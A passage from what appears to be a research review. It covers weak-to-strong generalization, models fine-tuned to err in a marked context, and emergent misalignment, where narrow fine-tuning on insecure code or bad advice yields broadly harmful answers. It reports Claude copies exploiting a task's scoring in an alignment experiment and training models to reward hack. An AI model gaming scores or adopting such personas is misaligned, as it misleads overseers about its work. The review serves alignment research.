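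Burns and colleagues also tried to make the intended feature more salient. They first trained students to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, without labels, and then trained them on the flawed preference labels. The added step raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes this result as support for the idea that models correct label errors when the true concept fits the data more simply than the supervisor's misunderstanding does. That is plausible, but Burns and colleagues did not measure salience, and some of the conversations contained answers from people or stronger models, which may have given the students extra information about quality.

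A human labeller may be easier to imitate than a small model, because pre-training text contains a lot about how people judge things and very little about how small models make mistakes. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their results may therefore be too optimistic about models that learn from people.

### Later results

The models in those experiments are now several generations old, but later theory supports the conclusion that the kind of error matters. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses linear regression students and teachers. The student reproduces the teacher's errors along the directions it learns, filters out noise along the others, and misses what the teacher misses. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows that the best choice of supervisor depends on how its errors align with the student's representation, as well as on their size.

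A student can also outperform its supervisor without knowing anything about the task beforehand. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study networks with random features, where a network's strength depends only on its width. In some cases the student does not improve on the teacher, but in favourable cases its error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error cuts the student's to a quarter. A positive PGR is therefore weak evidence that a language model had a truth feature before fine-tuning.

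The PGR can now be very high. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes a 2026 experiment with a Qwen teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. Two researchers spent a week refining known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a chat dataset. Several copies of Claude, working on their own, raised it to 0.97 in five more days. But Anthropic found that Claude had exploited the scoring in unexpected ways, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain vanished in production. A method that works for one dataset and one pair of models may not make students favour the truth in other settings.

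### Spurious correlations in weak labels

A teacher may also have learned a surface cue. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, use the example of telling cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. The minority group consists of animals in front of an unusual background. Let q be the minority group's share of the teacher's training data, and r its share of the images that the teacher labels for the student. On a balanced test set, the errors are proportional to

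teacher: p + (0.5 − q)²D

student: 1 + (r − q)²D

if there are plenty of images for the student and the two models represent the background in completely different ways. D measures how far apart the two groups are in the teacher's representation, relative to the spread within each group. The number p is at least 2 and grows with the number of dimensions the teacher uses for the background.

For example, let p = 2, D = 20 and q = 0.4, which gives the teacher an error of 2.2. The student's error is 1 if r is also 0.4, but 2.8 if r is 0.1. In the second case, the student does worse than its teacher however many images it sees. The results differ because this student learns the teacher's average behaviour over the images it gets, and the teacher is most reliable on the mix of backgrounds it was trained on. If the two models represent the background similarly, the student copies more of the teacher's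 errors and usually gains less.

Liu and colleagues tested this on four image datasets, with teachers and students drawn from five pre-trained vision models. They trained only classification heads on the frozen models. When the teacher's training data were balanced, students outperformed their teachers by more as the students' own data became more balanced. When the teacher's data were heavily skewed, students outperformed their teachers by the most when their own data were just as skewed, and by less as the minority share of those data rose. Counterexamples to a cue can therefore be less useful when a biased teacher labels them. By contrast, every counterexample in the experiments by Lovering and colleagues had a correct label.

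Retraining students on the examples they were most confident about, with a loss that penalizes disagreement with the labels less, raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. But the experiments did not include language models or compare several sizes of one model. The theory also assumes that the student and the teacher can both represent the correct rule and that the teacher's errors come from noisy, limited data, so it does not cover a labeller who consistently believes something false.

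### Models trained to err in a marked context

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether the truth stays readable when a model has learned to give systematically wrong answers. They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve tasks. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". Under Bob's rule for addition, for example, a sum counts as correct only if its first digit is one too high. When the task is to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob's answer depends on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not".

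Linear probes trained only on Alice's prompts usually still detected the right answer on Bob's. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best probe's AUROC was 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the floor of 0.53 to the ceiling of 0.87. Middle layers worked best, because probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth.

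More capable base models had higher recovery in the harder test, averaged over tasks and probe types. This suggests that the truth becomes easier to read regardless of what the model outputs. But Bob's answers may be readable on Alice's prompts too, since probes trained on his answers also failed to follow the model's output there. The experiment does not show whether the truth or Bob's answers become accessible faster.

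Fine-tuning also gave these models correct labels for Alice's prompts, which may have helped preserve the truth feature. A model trained only on flawed labels would lack that help. Mallen and colleagues add that a model might never rely on the truth, and might instead use something that differs from it only on questions people cannot check. A human simulator would do this by predicting human judgements, and a probe trained on questions people can check might then find those predictions instead of the truth.

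### When capability favours the truth

Greater capability should help a model learn the truth from flawed labels when the right answers are learnable but the mistakes are unpredictable. For example, no model can tell from the text when a labeller will click the wrong button. Such errors are noise, and a model with a clearer truth feature should need fewer labels to learn the truth despite them.

Systematic mistakes are more dangerous, and models of any size can easily learn some of them. When Burns and colleagues gave wrong labels to the longest prompts, student models began to copy these errors much sooner than they copied a weak model's errors. A labeller who judges long texts carelessly could have a similar effect.

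Greater capability could do the most harm on questions where misconceptions are popular. A small model may know neither the fact nor the misconception, but a large one has probably learned both, as well as which kinds of people get it wrong. Fine-tuning could then teach the large model either to state the fact or to predict what the labeller would say, depending on which feature is more salient, how common the mistakes are and how long training lasts. More labels from the same people could make this problem worse by giving the model more chances to learn their mistakes. Adding labels from people who make different mistakes would probably work better, because no single labeller's judgement would then fit all the data.

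## How narrow fine-tuning changes broad behaviour in models of different sizes

The third prediction was that larger models may learn wrong rules that are broad and coherent. Emergent misalignment may be an example. A developer fine-tunes a model on answers with one narrow fault, such as insecure code, and the model then gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Insecure code produces this effect consistently only in very large models, but other training data produce it in very small ones too.

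### From insecure code to harmful answers

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the rate of malicious answers was about 20% on eight questions selected for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

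Two rules fit this training data, because every example is a request for code. The narrow rule is to write flawed code when the user asks for code, and the broad rule is to harm the user whatever the request. The unintended rule here is the broad, more abstract one, whereas in the Paris example it relied on a surface cue.

### Size matters more for code than for advice

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on 5,400 coding examples. They trained one version of each model on secure answers and another on insecure ones, and repeated nearly all of this with a second random seed. Each version completed 240 sentences three times, and an AI judge scored the completions from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (aligned). Given the opening "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the secure version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship", while the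 insecure version described a confrontation with a gun.

The table gives the secure version's average score minus the insecure version's for nine of the models. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
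| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | 0.33 | −0.37* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8B | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4B | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed the effect with both seeds. With GPT-4o included, the correlation between size and the strength of the effect was 0.67, but that correlation depends on the models above 200 billion parameters, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. Models of the same size also differed a lot. For example, the effect was about twice as large in DeepSeek-V3.1 as in its base model. Schreiber and Goldstein also set the learning rate (which controls how far each training step changes the parameters) separately for each model, so size was not the only thing that varied.

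Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice instead of code made all 12 models misaligned, including the 4-billion-parameter model. The correlation with size rose to 0.90. Some of this is less surprising than the code result, because many test sentences are about harm and human safety, which are close to the subject of the training data.

The choice of data helps explain an apparent conflict with Turner and colleagues (2025), who produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. They trained their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that Turner and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers stayed coherent.

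The format of the training data affects emergent misalignment, as does its content. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) wrote the same material as either advice or code. One of their datasets consists of unpopular tastes, which can also cause emergent misalignment. In the code version, a user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite music, and the assistant writes one that returns a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Misalignment was 52.5% lower on average with code than with advice.

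Format alone does not explain why size should matter more for insecure code. Perhaps small models do not recognize the security flaws as harmful, while almost any model can recognize dangerous medical advice. The largest models would then learn the broad rule because only they can access the feature that suggests it. Researchers could test this by probing models of each size, before fine-tuning, for whether a piece of code is insecure.

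Size had no clear effect in a comparison of eight open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned each model on 13 datasets with the same settings and tested it for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They measured the change as

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after. A rise from 20% to 40% gives 0.25. The average across datasets and behaviours was 0.236 for Qwen3-8B and 0.197 for Qwen3-32B, and it was almost the same for the 4B and 12B Gemma 3 models (0.217 and 0.220).

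These results are compatible with a threshold above 200 billion parameters for insecure code, since none of the models was that large and fine-tuning them on insecure code produced almost no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions. But the results make it less likely that size has a steady effect on smaller models across many kinds of data. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Chua and colleagues had found a large difference within Qwen3 on medical data, with about 42% misaligned answers at 32B and at most 9% at 8B.

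The two newest models that Domingues and colleagues tested changed least, with an average of 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The Qwen result may be misleading because they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and in 48 of the model's 64 layers it did not reach the part that moves information between positions.

### How thoroughly the model learns the fault

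A larger model may seem to generalize a fault more broadly only because it learned the fault more thoroughly. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medicine, and tested them in others, such as home repairs. The rates of bad answers in the two domains approximately followed

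Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where p_in is the rate in the training domain and p_out the rate in the other domain. Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.6, for example, a rate of 50% in the training domain would go with 31% in the other domain, and a rate of 84% with 54%.

For a given pair of domains, different models fell close to the same line. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the penalty on large weights mostly moved a model along the line. If larger models follow the same line, a model that learns more from the same examples will also misbehave more elsewhere, even though it generalizes no differently. Studies of size should therefore compare models with equal rates of misbehaviour in the training domain. But the five models differ in size by only a factor of two, and the line fit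 some better than others. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted unsafe behaviour in a model left out of the fit, the median R² was 0.67.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that misalignment depends on how closely the model fits its training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules. Runs with lower training loss had lower alignment scores (a correlation of 0.84 on 320 questions about harmful topics). No schedule gave a clearly better-behaved model at a similar loss.

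Stopping training early can prevent much of the misalignment when the training data are code. In five of the seven runs where Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment, an earlier checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the coding task and showed no significant misalignment. GPT-4o's developer does not release intermediate checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead lowered the model's learning rate to 3% of the default. This reduced the difference between the secure and insecure versions from 2.38 to 0.56 points, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task.

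These findings need not conflict with the line that Mukherjee and colleagues found. Measured in standard deviations of a normal curve, the step from 93% to 99% is as large as the step from 50% to 80%, so late gains on the task could bring a large increase elsewhere.

Early stopping does not reliably prevent misalignment. When models were fine-tuned on medical advice, misalignment appeared so early that no version had both learned 90% of the task and stayed aligned. A version that shows no significant misalignment may still be easy to misalign. Schreiber and Goldstein gave Qwen3-235B several system prompts that encouraged bad behaviour. The early-stopped version gave misaligned answers 43 to 48% of the time, close to the fully trained version (52 to 53%) and well above the one trained on secure code (21 to 27%).

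More diverse data could also keep the fault narrow. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in GPT-4o's training data, and found misalignment once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. But correct health answers contradict both the narrow rule (give bad answers about health) and the broad one (give bad answers about everything). Adding correct answers on other topics would be a better test, because they contradict only the broad rule.

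### Directions and personas behind the change

If the broad rule relies on an abstract feature, that feature should be detectable in the activations. Soligo and colleagues (2025) computed a mass-mean direction from a misaligned model's misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction to an ordinary model's activations made that model misaligned, and erasing it from several misaligned models made them behave better. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice had very similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

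Wang and colleagues looked for such features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, few of which are active at once. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations for pre-training text, then checked which features became more active after fine-tuning on bad answers. The feature with the most influence on misalignment responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

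OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes personas as types of people that a model can start to act like. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn many personas in pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the ones that make such answers more likely. A feature they call the "toxic persona" was already more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, even though the model's own answers did not yet show any misalignment.

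Results from reinforcement learning give some support to this account. OpenAI's o3-mini also became broadly misaligned when Wang and colleagues rewarded it for incorrect answers. They think the broad concept was probably already in the model and easy for training to reach, because a reward carries much less information than a written answer.

Misalignment may also come from losing a good feature. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes an "assistant persona" feature whose activity fell more than any other's in misaligned models. Strengthening this feature brought their misalignment scores below 1%.

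Some evidence also counts against a single direction for misalignment. In Olmo-3.1-32B, Li and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.77 between the directions for bad medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. Erasing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, whereas erasing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.28%. The broad rule that a model learns therefore seems to depend on its training data. In support of this, Domingues and colleagues found that 68% of pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight original questions differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours.

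A surface cue such as answer length can also distort these experiments. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, alternately trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky and sound financial advice. About 40 examples of sound advice seemed to remove the misalignment caused by the risky advice, and further training on risky advice did not bring it back. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, risky advice misaligned the model again. They also found that a sudden turn in the direction of the trained weights, which Turner and colleagues had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently match changes in behaviour.

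### Predicting which questions will draw harmful answers

The earlier calculation for a linear head showed that training on a text affects a new prompt in proportion to the dot product of their activations. Suppose every prompt's activation has a component of 3 along a direction common to all requests and 4 along a direction specific to its topic. Training on one coding prompt then has an effect of 9 + 16 = 25 on other coding prompts and 9 on prompts about other topics, or 36% as much.

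This share falls to 20% if a larger model separates topics more clearly, with a topic component of 6, but rises to 69% if the common component is 6 instead. A fault could therefore spread less or more in a larger model, depending on which features become more accessible.

Li and colleagues found that a fault learned in fine-tuning spreads mainly to prompts that the model represents similarly to the training prompts. Using the model as it was before fine-tuning, they measured how far the activation for each of 822 prompts was from the average activation for the training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. For answers from before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

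These figures overstate how predictable the score for a single prompt is, since Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer. Distance could also be a proxy for how open-ended a prompt is, since open-ended prompts were closer to the three advice datasets and leave more room for a harmful answer. This could not explain the result for insecure code, where distance and open-endedness were not strongly related.

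When Li and colleagues instead told the original models to be evil, distance did not consistently predict how harmful the answers were. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general switch to an evil persona. The finding does not rule out a persona feature that fine-tuning strengthens more on some prompts than on others.

Zhang and colleagues used only a model's activations from before fine-tuning to predict how harmless its answers to each question would be afterwards. Their predictions explained between 22 and 52% of the variation among questions in two Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters. Activations from the base models worked about as well as those from the instruction-tuned models, so much of the relevant information was present after pre-training. A classifier given only the question's text might also do well, because a question's topic affects how easy it is to answer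 harmfully.

Both studies predict which questions a given model will answer badly, but not which models will become most misaligned, so they cannot explain the differences between model sizes.

### Is accessibility the cause?

Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the two rules more directly and found, according to Zhang and colleagues, that fine-tuning reaches the broad solution much more easily than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability. We would expect this if pre-training had made the broad feature more accessible. But the broad rule could also be easier to learn for other reasons, such as not requiring the model to check whether the user wants code.

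The experiments with directions and personas show that certain features can produce misalignment, but they don't show that fine-tuning strengthens those features because they are accessible. Mukherjee and colleagues' results complicate that idea. In Qwen2.5-14B, adding a harmful direction to the activations had the strongest effect in the middle layers, but when different layers were trained, the slope β generally fell from the earliest layers to the latest. If fine-tuning spread the fault through the same feature, we might expect training the middle layers to spread it most.

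Training only the last three layers gave a lower slope than full training for all ten pairs of domains, by a median of 0.28. The model could still learn to give unsafe answers in the training domain. How far a fault spreads therefore depends partly on which parameters training can change, even when the model starts with the same features. Sycophancy, however, spread almost completely wherever the training took place.

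*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed a model before the narrow training. They used prefixes that give the model a role, such as a playful mentor or a competitor. They first trained the model to respond to 8,000 web texts under one of these prefixes as it would under its default prefix. Then, under the same role prefix, they taught it a behaviour such as reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

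The first step made the behaviour spread further in all nine conditions. For reward hacking, narrowness (how much the behaviour stays confined to its training context) fell from 18.5 points to −0.1 for the mentor and from 34.6 to 2.0 for the competitor. This is good causal evidence that a model's state before fine-tuning affects how broadly it generalizes. But the first step changed the model's outputs as well as its activations. It also made two contexts more alike, which is different from making a broad feature more accessible than a narrow one.
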